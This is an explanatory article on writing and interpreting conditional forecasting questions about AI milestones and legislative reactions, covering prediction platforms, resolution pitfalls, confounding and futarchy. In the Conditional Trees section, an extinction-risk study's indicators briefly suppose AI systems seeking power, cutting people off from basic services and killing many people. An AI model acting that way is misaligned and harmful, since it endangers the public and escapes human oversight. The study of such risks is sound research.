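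Metaculus has already resolved a question with a shorter window, which asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it. The question attracted 121 forecasters and resolved no. It shows that a platform can run and resolve a question whose window has no fixed start date, although the starting event here was a product release, which is much easier to date than a capability.

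The best-documented milestone-indexed question on the site is *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), which asks for the time from weak AGI, a less demanding milestone than full AGI, to the first superintelligent AI. It doesn't close until 2150, so it can still be useful if weak AGI arrives late. Forecasters give a probability distribution over the length of the gap. In November 2024 they put 2% on about a day or less and 11% on more than 50 years. The medians below come from that question and a separate one on the date of weak AGI.

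| | November 2024 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of weak AGI | October 2, 2027 | September 27, 2027 | September 3, 2027 |
| Median months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 42.2 | 32.6 | 28.1 |
| Forecasters on the number of months | 283 | 332 | 357 |

Here the milestone's forecast date ended up within a month of where it had started, although in March 2026 it had been as late as April 2028, while the lag shrank by a third. People who favor milestone-indexed forecasts usually expect the reverse, with the date moving and the lag staying the same. This lag depends on the speed of AI research, not on any legislature, so the change is weak evidence about how long institutions take to react. But it does show that forecasters can revise a lag even when the milestone's date hasn't moved much.

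Other Metaculus questions use only calendar dates. One series follows *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and government oversight escalates. Someone who thinks the scenario has the right events in the right order, but two years too early, would have to give many of its dated steps a low probability. In late 2025, Metaculus also had a 20% forecast that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029.

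### Refunds on Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share's price serves as a probability. Users trade in a play currency called mana, start with 1,000 of it, and can write their own markets. A conditional market can resolve "N/A" if its condition isn't met. Manifold then reverses all the trades, so everyone gets their stake back and anyone who had bought low and sold high loses the profit.

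Refunds reduce the expected profit from correcting a wrong price. Suppose a market on the testing law applies only if Google DeepMind reports a crossing by the end of 2027, and bets are refunded otherwise. The price is 30%, but a trader thinks it should be 40%. In an ordinary market, she could expect to make 10 mana on 100 shares bought at 0.30 mana each. If the chance of a report is 31%, as FutureSearch estimates, she can expect to make only about 3 in this one. Her mana is tied up in the meantime, so she would probably do better to bet on something else.

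Some users have proposed letting people trade shares in the N/A outcome, which would pay out if the condition failed. Manifold would then not need to reverse earlier trades, and the price of an N/A share would reflect traders' estimate of the chance that the condition would fail. In September 2025, traders gave only a 5% chance that Manifold would try this on at least one market by the end of the year.

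Manifold's users write the rules for their markets, so some markets take forms that Metaculus's conditional pairs don't allow. In one, traders bet on whether superintelligence will arrive within six months of the site's users declaring, in a monthly poll, that weak AGI exists. Another, *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, uses the milestone as a deadline and pays out on each listed event that happens before a company releases a sufficiently general system to customers. If one of those events were the passage of a law, forecasters would be estimating whether Congress will pass it before the milestone, not how long afterwards.

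Manifold's *Which UBI policy will be adopted after mass unemployment due to AI?* is about a reaction by the US or British government, and it resolves only after AI has caused mass unemployment. But it had only 19 traders and Ṁ522 in trades, about half of what a new user gets for free. The prices of its four answers added up to 165%, although only one answer can win under the rules.

Markets on whether AI laws will pass by a set date also had few traders. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, which also counts executive orders, stood at 26% with 34 traders. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* stood at 35% with seven. "Mythos+" means models roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, or better, at hacking or biology. This capability level only defines which laws count, and the market's deadline is December 31,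 2026.

### Polymarket and Kalshi

Trading volume is much higher on Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out prediction markets tracking IPOs, valuations for private companies* (2026) reported that Polymarket had recorded nearly $39 billion in US trading volume for the year by May 2026. Little of this activity helps with conditional questions about AI. In January 2026, *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, put sports at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. The columnist suspected that both sites lacked the right questions, because many important ones are long-term, conditional or hard to resolve.

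Kalshi has a contract on AI law, which the crypto wallet Solflare also lists. According to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, it pays out if a bill becomes law by January 1, 2027 and restricts products that use large language models, for example by limiting how companies train them or what people may use them for. A law that only required tests before release might not count. The contract is tied to a calendar date, and its price was 32% in March 2026.

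Neither company appears to offer a standard contract that refunds traders when a condition fails. Polymarket runs on software called Conditional Tokens, according to ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit*, but a "condition" in that software is any question that someone will answer later, as Gnosis' *Developer Guide* explains. Every ordinary yes-or-no market therefore has one. Polymarket does give refunds, but Polymarket Guide describes them as a remedy for rare mistakes, such as opening a market on something that has already happened.

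Both companies have added parlays, which are bets that several things will all happen. Kalshi opened its version to all users around the end of 2025 with football and basketball markets, according to RotoGrinders' *Kalshi Fully Launches Combos Feature for Parlay-Style Prediction Markets*. By August 2026, Polymarket's US site was testing its own version, officially called "Combinatorial Athletic Outcome Contracts" (O'Boyle, 2026).

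A parlay is not a conditional bet, because the buyer loses the stake if either event fails to happen. But a reader can get a conditional probability from one by division:

P(law | milestone) = P(milestone and law) ÷ P(milestone)

If a parlay on both the milestone and a law cost 6 cents and a bet on the milestone alone cost 30 cents, the implied chance of the law, given the milestone, would be 20%. This estimate is unreliable for unlikely milestones because small price changes move it a lot. If the bet on the milestone cost 5 cents, a rise in the parlay's price from 1 cent to 2 would raise the implied chance from 20% to 40%. The method also requires parlays on AI and legislation, and the parlays launched so far are mainly about sports.

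### Choosing conditions with conditional trees

On most platforms, users choose whatever conditions interest them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the conditions that would change people's minds most. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent track records. Each participant gave a probability for the "ultimate question" of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They also named events they thought were at least 10% likely and would shift this probability substantially, usually at three successive dates along one path. With the interviewer, they built a tree in which each event changed the probability of what came after.

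The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers then cut the list to 13, using these quick forecasts and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views well. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts who were worried about AI answered a random selection. The researchers later restored two dropped questions.

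To measure how informative a question was, the researchers calculated how far its answer would move a person's forecast on average. Write p for the person's current probability of extinction, and q for the new probability after learning the answer. The size of the change is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is zero if the answer changes nothing, and it grows as q moves away from p. The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. Dividing by the highest possible value, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the question should remove.

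One superforecaster, for example, put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be cutting large numbers of people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. The forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if that happened and lower it to about 0.05% if it did not. The formula gives 25%, which is very high for a question that will probably resolve no.

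The table gives the average share of uncertainty that selected indicators would remove for each group.

| Indicator | By | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the global response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting or other basics | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
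| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Heavy AI spending, with alignment very hard and too little political attention to safety | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned, meaning that it reliably behaves as intended | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The rankings are fragile because the superforecaster with the 25% score accounts for about 3.1 of the 3.6 points in the second row, and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant among the superforecasters. The comparison with existing platforms is somewhat firmer. Of 13 questions from the interviews, nine scored higher than all ten of the popular AI questions that the researchers took from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

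Two of the indicators in the table include a failure by governments to respond well, so the reaction is evidence about a later outcome. Someone interested in regulation could reverse the method by making the testing law the ultimate question and asking congressional staff which AI milestones would most change their estimate of its chances.

The institute posted its four most informative near-term indicators in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), each with a conditional pair on extinction. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) is about whether the policy response to such a disaster will be insufficient. The forecast from 34 people was 78% in 2025, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. This is a forecast of how institutions will react to a catastrophe rather than to a capability milestone.

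### Starting the clock when the parent resolves

Forecasting the testing law requires a child question that opens on the day Google DeepMind reports a crossing and closes twelve months later. Metaculus's rules for conditional pairs don't provide for this. A writer could get close by making a separate pair for each quarter in which the report might come. For example, if the first report comes between January and March 2028, will Congress pass the law by the end of March 2029? To cover five years, Metaculus would need 20 parent questions and 20 child questions, and at most one of the 20 "if yes" branches could receive a score.

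AI forecasting tools make the extra work easier. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a tool that forecasts an outcome both with and without a given condition. It produces both forecasts together to keep them consistent, and it can handle numbers and dates as well as yes-or-no questions. Users can also attach a different condition to each row of a table, so one run could cover all 20 quarters. They would still have to wait for the milestone to find out whether any row's forecast was accurate.

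The "if no" branch is harder to design because, without a milestone, there is no obvious day on which to start counting twelve months. One solution is to ask every January, until the milestone is reached, whether Congress will pass the law in the next twelve months if the milestone isn't reached in that time. A platform could score those forecasts each year, and the results would show whether its forecasters understood Congress.

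## How are these questions resolved, and what goes wrong?

Some forecasting questions can't be resolved. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) say that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. A conditional question can fail in either the parent (the condition) or the child (the outcome). If each had an independent 8% chance of failing, about 15% of conditional questions would have at least one faulty part. That figure excludes branches that a platform annuls because their condition didn't come true.

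### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out both the rules and the goal. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, but only with an adapted test setup. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup. A question about when a model will first reach 90% therefore resolves differently depending on which setup counts. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had already scored 99.9% with the adapted setup in September, but neither model has reached 90% with the standard setup.

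The two setups differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. In the standard setup, the model keeps whatever notes it writes down, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup rose with the effort setting, from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at maximum.

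Naming an evaluator, the usual remedy for an ambiguous milestone, isn't enough here because ARC Prize published both scores. The question's writer also has to name the setup and the effort level. The writer should say whether later corrections count, since Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported revisions to five metrics after the launch. The drawback of naming a setup is that the evaluator may retire it before any model reaches 90% on it. Another remedy is to post a separate question for each setup, but this divides the forecasters, and many AI policy questions have only a few dozen.

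A forecaster interested in reactions should also consider which score officials will hear about. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score and describes the benchmark as saturated. If Congress reacted to that announcement, a clock tied to the standard setup would not yet have started.

### A milestone made of old tests

Metaculus has a question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive. About 1,800 people had forecast on it by late October 2026, when Metaculus still listed it as open. To resolve it, a single system has to do four things:

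- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, by convincing judges in a text conversation that it is human
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

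OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which is far more difficult than school mathematics, so school mathematics can't be keeping the question open. A model that good is also unlikely to do badly on pronouns.

The Turing test is a bigger obstacle. The Loebner Prize held its last contest in 2019, so no system can win the medal now. Metaculus resolved a separate question about that medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as ambiguous. For the weak-AGI question, Metaculus administrators have interpreted the criterion as an adversarial test with well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this makes it the hardest of the four criteria, because only it involves an opponent. A system would also have to pretend to be human, but companies generally train their chatbots to say they are AI.

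The video game and the single-system rule are a different kind of obstacle, because a developer has little commercial reason to train its best model on a game from 1984 and then put the same model through the other three tests. A trader in the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave these two requirements as the reason for betting on no.

The question may therefore be open only because nobody has run all four tests on one system, rather than because every system would fail. If so, the median date of September 2027 is partly a forecast of when someone will run them. For a question about whether a law will pass within twelve months of weak AGI, the twelve months would start just as late, so a law that Congress passed in response to the abilities the tests were meant to capture could come too early to count.

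One remedy is a resolution council, which can disregard an obsolete test. The criteria for Metaculus's question on the first fully general AI system allow its author and two AI experts chosen by the author to resolve it by majority vote. But forecasters then have to predict the council's judgment as well as the technology. The Manifold market relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one user refused to bet on the grounds that such experts are biased.

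Newer tests may become outdated even faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Training compute as a proxy

Lawmakers already set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It might seem a cleaner milestone because it is a single number. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Union's threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models is 10²⁵.

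But a developer can build a very capable model without crossing the Californian line. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). "The first model above 10²⁶ operations" is thus a poor proxy for "the first dangerous model", much as the Bank of England found unemployment a poor proxy for spare capacity.

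A second proxy, pretraining loss, has a similar weakness. It measures how badly a model predicts text before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and carry out tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it to set limits on their models. But pretraining loss can miss differences in capability. In Kaplan's figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

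A compute threshold can also catch so many models that crossing it becomes routine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

Regulators can change a proxy as it becomes outdated. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the definitions in SB 53 are due for an update every year. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only to select models for closer testing, and supplementing it with other measures.

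A forecasting platform has less freedom, because lowering the threshold while a question is open changes what existing forecasts refer to. The question writer can instead set several definitions at the start, such as 10²⁶ operations, 10²⁵ operations and a score on a named test, and resolve each one separately. This is more work for forecasters, and the answers may conflict, but a conflict is useful because it shows that the forecast depended on the choice of proxy.

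### A condition that never came true

In one Metaculus conditional pair, the parent question was whether three AI labs would constrain their models' capabilities before 2026, and the child question was the date of AGI. The median date among the 15 forecasters was May 2030 if the labs constrained capabilities and April 2028 if they did not. The parent resolved no, so Metaculus annulled the May 2030 forecast, and its accuracy can never be checked.

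The subject came up again within a year, when Pachocki proposed that each company adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures, but not a limit based on loss alone. By then the pair's condition had lapsed almost eleven months earlier.

A later cutoff would have kept the pair open, but any score would have taken longer to arrive. The writer could also have written separate pairs for restraint by one, two and three labs. Restraint by fewer labs is more likely, so the platform would have a better chance of scoring at least one pair. But restraint by one lab may have little effect on the date of AGI, and accurate forecasts for one lab would be little evidence that the forecast for three is accurate.

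### A milestone just before the deadline

A condition can also come true too late to leave much time for the outcome. Suppose Congress has a 36% chance of passing the testing law within twelve months of a milestone, and is equally ready to act at any point in those months. Now suppose the milestone and the law share a deadline of December 31, and the milestone is equally likely to come on any day of that year. Congress then has an average of six months to act, and the chance of a law by the deadline falls to 19%.

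Even without a milestone, questions with short windows tend to resolve no. Bosse and colleagues looked at questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, including several on European Union deadlines. The answer was almost always no, because such institutions work slowly. A reader who sees many short-window questions resolve no might conclude that governments ignore AI milestones, when the questions simply allowed too little time.

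The direct remedy is to start the window at the trigger. One question in the same study came close to this. It was whether at least three states would pay to keep national parks open "during the shutdown" if a US government shutdown occurred between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The states' time to act started with the shutdown, however late it came. But the trigger was loosely worded. The actual shutdown had begun on October 1 and had not ended by October 15, so the answer depended on whether "occurs" meant "begins" or "is under way".

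The main drawback is that the question has no fixed closing date, so the platform needs a final date after which it stops waiting for the milestone. A simpler fix is to set the child question's deadline twelve months after the parent question's. Institutions then have at least a year to react to any milestone reached by the parent question's deadline, and longer if it is reached early.

### Capabilities that outsiders cannot see

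Until December 2026, outsiders had to guess whether a Claude model had crossed 10²⁶ operations, and their guesses were usually too high. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), recalled estimating about 3 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Opus 4 series. After the company's disclosure, he thought several of those models had probably used less than 10²⁶. A question that relied on the best public estimate could have resolved yes for a model that never crossed the threshold.

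Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work there, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Someone writing a forecasting question could name one of these evaluators to judge whether a capability exists.

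METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows the drawback of this. Anthropic let METR look closely at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Even with full access, researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. A platform could resolve a question using METR's conclusion, but forecasters who disagreed would have little to check it against.

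Measuring time from public disclosure avoids the problem, but it can put events in the wrong order. If a company briefed officials privately and they acted before the public report, their reaction would be dated before the milestone that prompted it. Under the question's rules, the reaction would then count as a coincidence, or the question would be annulled.

### Was the law a response?

Two questions in Bosse and colleagues' set were about NATO forces shooting down Russian aircraft in late 2025. Any shooting over NATO territory counted for drones, but for crewed aircraft it had to be "in response to an unauthorized incursion". This condition makes the question only a little harder to resolve, because a government that shot down a fighter jet would explain why within hours.

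Legislatures seldom have one clear motive. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A forecaster who predicted that states would respond to advances in AI could count both frameworks as successes, but a critic could answer that New York and Illinois were following California.

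If a question counts any qualifying law, regardless of why it passed, the resolver needs only the law's text and date. But laws with no connection to the milestone then count too. Requiring a bill's sponsors to mention the milestone would not help much, because sponsors can attach a new reason to an old bill, as Senators Hawley and Blumenthal did with the Risk Evaluation Act.

### Questions written by AI

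Writing careful criteria takes time, and AI systems can now do much of the work. Bosse and colleagues built a system that takes a news article or company report, searches the web and drafts several questions, then adds detailed resolution criteria. Other AI agents rate each draft on its quality, how unambiguous it is and how easily another agent could resolve it, and reject any draft that doesn't get the top rating on all three. The system kept 1,499 of 14,073 drafts, about one in nine.

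Outside forecasters rejected about 8% of a sample of the surviving questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. An expert then resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found that three needed annulling. The researchers therefore estimate an annulment rate of about 3.9%, roughly half that of Metaculus. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the plausible range, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate, and because all the automated questions resolved within about three months, so their definitions had little time to become outdated.

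Missing data caused all three annulments, and none came from a dispute about wording. In one case a government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and in the other two the source named in the criteria didn't publish the figures needed. Naming a single source makes a question precise, but the question can't be resolved as written if that source doesn't provide the data.

AI systems also resolved the questions, with an estimated error rate of 4.9%. They were reluctant to annul questions, and missed two of the three annulments that the expert found. They had the most trouble proving that something had not happened when the event was too obscure to make the news. Among questions about reactions to AI, those about laws should therefore be easier to resolve than those about company security. Anyone can confirm from the public record that Congress has not passed a testing law, but there may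 be no public sign of whether a company has moved its model weights to better-guarded machines.

The researchers leave conditional questions mostly to future work, although they consider them perhaps the most promising extension.

### Rewriting a vague question

Two people who agree on every fact could still give different answers to the question "Will the government regulate AI soon after it can do its own research?" The table replaces each phrase of that question, and the right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the new question.

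| Vague wording | Resolvable wording |
|---|---|
| Will the government | Will the United States enact a federal statute |
| regulate AI | under which some AI models must undergo testing before release, by a government agency or an independent body that the government has approved, |
| soon after | within 365 days after the date on which |
| it can do its own research? | Google DeepMind first publishes a report stating that one of its models has reached an alert threshold for machine-learning research and development? |

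"Enact" means that a law counts even before it takes effect, and "publishes" means that the time period begins at disclosure. Under the clause about independent bodies, a law modeled on the MONITOR Act would count.

The question also needs some fine print:

- Any statute that fits counts, whatever reasons its sponsors give.
- If such a statute becomes law before the report, the platform annuls the question.
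- If Google DeepMind publishes no such report by the end of 2035, the platform annuls the question.
- If the company renames or drops its thresholds, three people named in advance decide by majority vote whether a new one is equivalent.
- The resolver takes the date of the report from Google DeepMind's website and the date of the law from the official congressional record.

Each rule has a drawback. The question now depends on one company, so a rival could automate AI research first without starting the forecast period. Adding reports from other companies would fix that, but their thresholds differ, so what counts as reaching the milestone would depend on which company reported it. Annulling the question if a law passes before the milestone keeps the forecast about what follows the milestone, but it also discards the cases in which Congress acted in good time.

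The 365-day limit creates another problem. Suppose Google DeepMind publishes its report on May 1, 2028, Congress passes the law on April 27, 2029, and the president signs it on May 4. The question resolves no because the signing came three days late. Hardly anyone could dispute the ruling, but a forecaster who had said 90% would get the same poor score as if Congress had never held a vote. The question writer can avoid this by asking how many days will pass between the report and the law, with an extra option for no law within five years.

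## Does the conditional probability show what the milestone would cause?

Suppose forecasters give the testing law a 30% chance of passing in 2028 if Google DeepMind reports a crossing by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance if it does not. Both forecasts could be exactly right even if a report made the law more likely, so the difference of 20 percentage points doesn't show that a report would reduce the law's chances.

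### A gap with the wrong sign

Assume that the federal government takes either a light or a strict approach to AI in 2027, with equal probability. Under the light approach companies develop models faster, so an early crossing is more likely, and Congress is less willing to pass AI laws of any kind. With invented numbers:

| | Light approach | Strict approach |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing reported by the end of 2027 | 80% | 20% |
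| Law in 2028 after a report | 20% | 70% |
| Law in 2028 without a report | 10% | 60% |

Whichever approach the government takes, a report raises the chance of a law by ten percentage points. But 80% of the worlds with a report have light regulation, so the chance of a law in those worlds is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%. Only 20% of the worlds without a report have light regulation, so the chance of a law there is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%.

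Keeping the two approaches equally likely in both cases isolates the effect of the report. The chance of a law is then 45% with a report and 35% without one, an increase of ten percentage points. The conditional probabilities show a 30-point decrease instead, because they compare a group of mostly light-approach worlds with a group of mostly strict-approach ones.

The government's approach is a confounder, meaning it is a cause of both the condition and the outcome. P(law | report) is 30% here. Statisticians write P(law | do(report)) for the chance of the law if someone made the report happen and left everything before it unchanged. That chance is 45%. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gave an early example in 2015, in which Kim Jong-Un's hold on power in North Korea affected both who won a US election and whether the country suffered a nuclear attack.

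A platform could ask for a separate pair under each approach, and both pairs would then show the ten-point increase. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight considers this remedy in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) but advises against it. Dynomight points out that the question writer would have to control for everything that influences both the condition and the outcome, and for nothing that the condition itself influences. For example, controlling for an incident caused by the new model would be a mistake, because such an incident may be how a crossing leads to a law.

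### Fast worlds and slow worlds

The deadline "by the end of 2027" also gives more weight to scenarios where AI is advancing quickly. Suppose fast progress has a 40% chance, and a report by then has a 60% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Learning that the report came in time raises the probability of fast progress from 40% to 80%.

Worlds where AI advances quickly probably differ in other ways that matter to Congress. Rival companies may reach similar capabilities within months, and AI companies may have more money for lobbying. A forecast that assumes an early report includes these effects. If the report comes in 2032 instead, Congress will also have had five more years to prepare. The "if no" branch covers worlds where the report comes in 2028, in 2032 or never.

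So a company can't use the pair of forecasts to predict what would happen if it held a model back. If Google DeepMind reached the threshold in 2027 but waited until 2032 to report it, its rivals would still be advancing quickly, so forecasts for worlds where progress was too slow to reach the threshold before 2032 would not apply.

### Hanson's decision markets and Dynomight's objection

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organizations use conditional markets to choose what to do. He later named the government version futarchy. In his slides *Conditional Markets*, traders price the chance of war if the United States moves troops and the chance if it does not, and the decision maker compares the two. In *Decision Markets for Policy Advice* (2006), he argues that bad policy comes mainly from a lack of information, and that speculative markets produce information as a byproduct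 of trading. Congress could use such markets to compare the risk of a serious AI incident with and without the testing law.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight objects that these prices mix cause and correlation. Imagine that traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard rumors that the chair of its board wants to ruin him. Firing Musk would suggest that the rumors are true and that the chair might wreck the company next, so traders would expect a lower share price if the board fires him, even though they think the firing itself would help. Similarly, a vote for the testing law might suggest that members of Congress had seen alarming classified evidence, so traders could expect more incidents with the law than without it, even if the law prevents some.

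Hanson replies that this bias arises when decision makers act on information that isn't in the price. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends either letting the market price determine the decision or letting insiders trade so that the price includes what they know. He also plots a range of possible relationships between the outcomes of two choices and concludes that the problem is rare.

Dynomight thinks basing the decision on prices doesn't help, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy shares in each coin that pay $1 for heads. At the close, the operator flips the coin with the higher price and refunds trades on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but shares in B are worth more if traders might learn before the close which way B always lands. If it's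 heads, B's price rises and the shares pay out, and if it's tails, the price collapses and traders get their money back.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this market and that coin B's price rose to about 90%. The newsletter calls the case avoidable because it needs known odds and a scheduled revelation, and compares it to gerrymandering in an electoral system. Bailey's rules revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close, so the final prices were right. Dynomight then designed a version in which each day brings a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and a 1-in-30 chance that the truth comes out. Coin B's shares are worth about 74 cents in that version, so if the market closes before the truth comes out, the operator flips the worse coin.

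Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), accepts that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes holding a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* answers that the bias can come from the traders themselves. Suppose someone proposes building a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. The statue would do slight harm, but traders believe the market would approve it only if the economy were strong. They therefore pay more for shares conditional on approval, and the higher price gets the statue approved. The only basis for this belief is that other traders share it, but a trader who ignores it loses money.

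The essay's field evidence is weaker. In the mid-2000s Ford ran prediction markets on whether customers would like possible car features. Each market would be settled only if Ford tested the feature. Prices for unpromising features were much too high, perhaps because traders thought any feature worth testing must have some merit. But Ford may have refunded trades on features it never showed to customers, which could also explain the high prices.

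### Deciding at random

One way to get causal estimates is to make the condition random. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die after trading ends. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision maker can use the prices to decide. On 20, the trades stand and a coin flip settles the decision. Traders can then profit only by predicting what happens after a coin flip, and the result of the flip doesn't depend on the economy or the decision maker's motives.

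*No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes making only 0.1% of decisions at random and making the subsidies for traders 1,000 times larger to compensate. EDT is evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the world. The critic who proposed the bronze bull replies that this would encourage manipulation. Suppose officials award 1% of contracts at random, and otherwise choose the bidder with the higher market price 80% of the time. The worse of two bidders could afford to risk nearly 160 times the contract's value to push up its own price, because it would lose that money only 0.5% of the time. Supporters answer that larger subsidies would also attract traders to correct the price.

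Neither side's argument helps much with AI milestones, because nobody can randomize whether an AI system gains a capability or whether Congress passes a law. A company could randomize whether it announces a result now or in six months, but only if it agreed to.

Close calls could substitute for random assignment. Dynomight describes Hanson's suggestion of a market on a presidential election that counts only if the vote is nearly tied, when the winner is almost a matter of chance. A platform could likewise restrict a question to models that score within two percentage points of a 90% milestone. Luck would largely determine which of these models reached 90%, so a difference in how officials reacted would mostly be an effect of reaching it. But this would measure the effect of the headline rather than of greater capability, since models that score 89% and 91% have almost the same abilities.

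### Rewarding honesty about the road not taken

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows that refunds can also reward experts for lying. In its example, a manager is choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she is honest, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the forecast for B. If she corrects A's forecast and pushes B's below 70%, the manager hires A. She then earns a reward for the correction and loses nothing for lying about B, because trades on the developer who isn't hired are refunded.

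Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty an expert's single best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the decision maker picks an option with probability *d*, the market should divide the expert's ordinary score *s* by *d*. That option then contributes *d* × *s*/*d* = *s* to the expert's expected score, so the expert gains nothing by making it more or less likely.

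This requires the decision maker to commit to known probabilities and sometimes carry out a bad option. If an option with a 1% chance comes up, the scores are multiplied by 100, and the decision maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. The proof also assumes that experts are neutral about risk, consider one forecast at a time and have no stake in the decision, but an AI company forecasting the effects of a testing law would have one.

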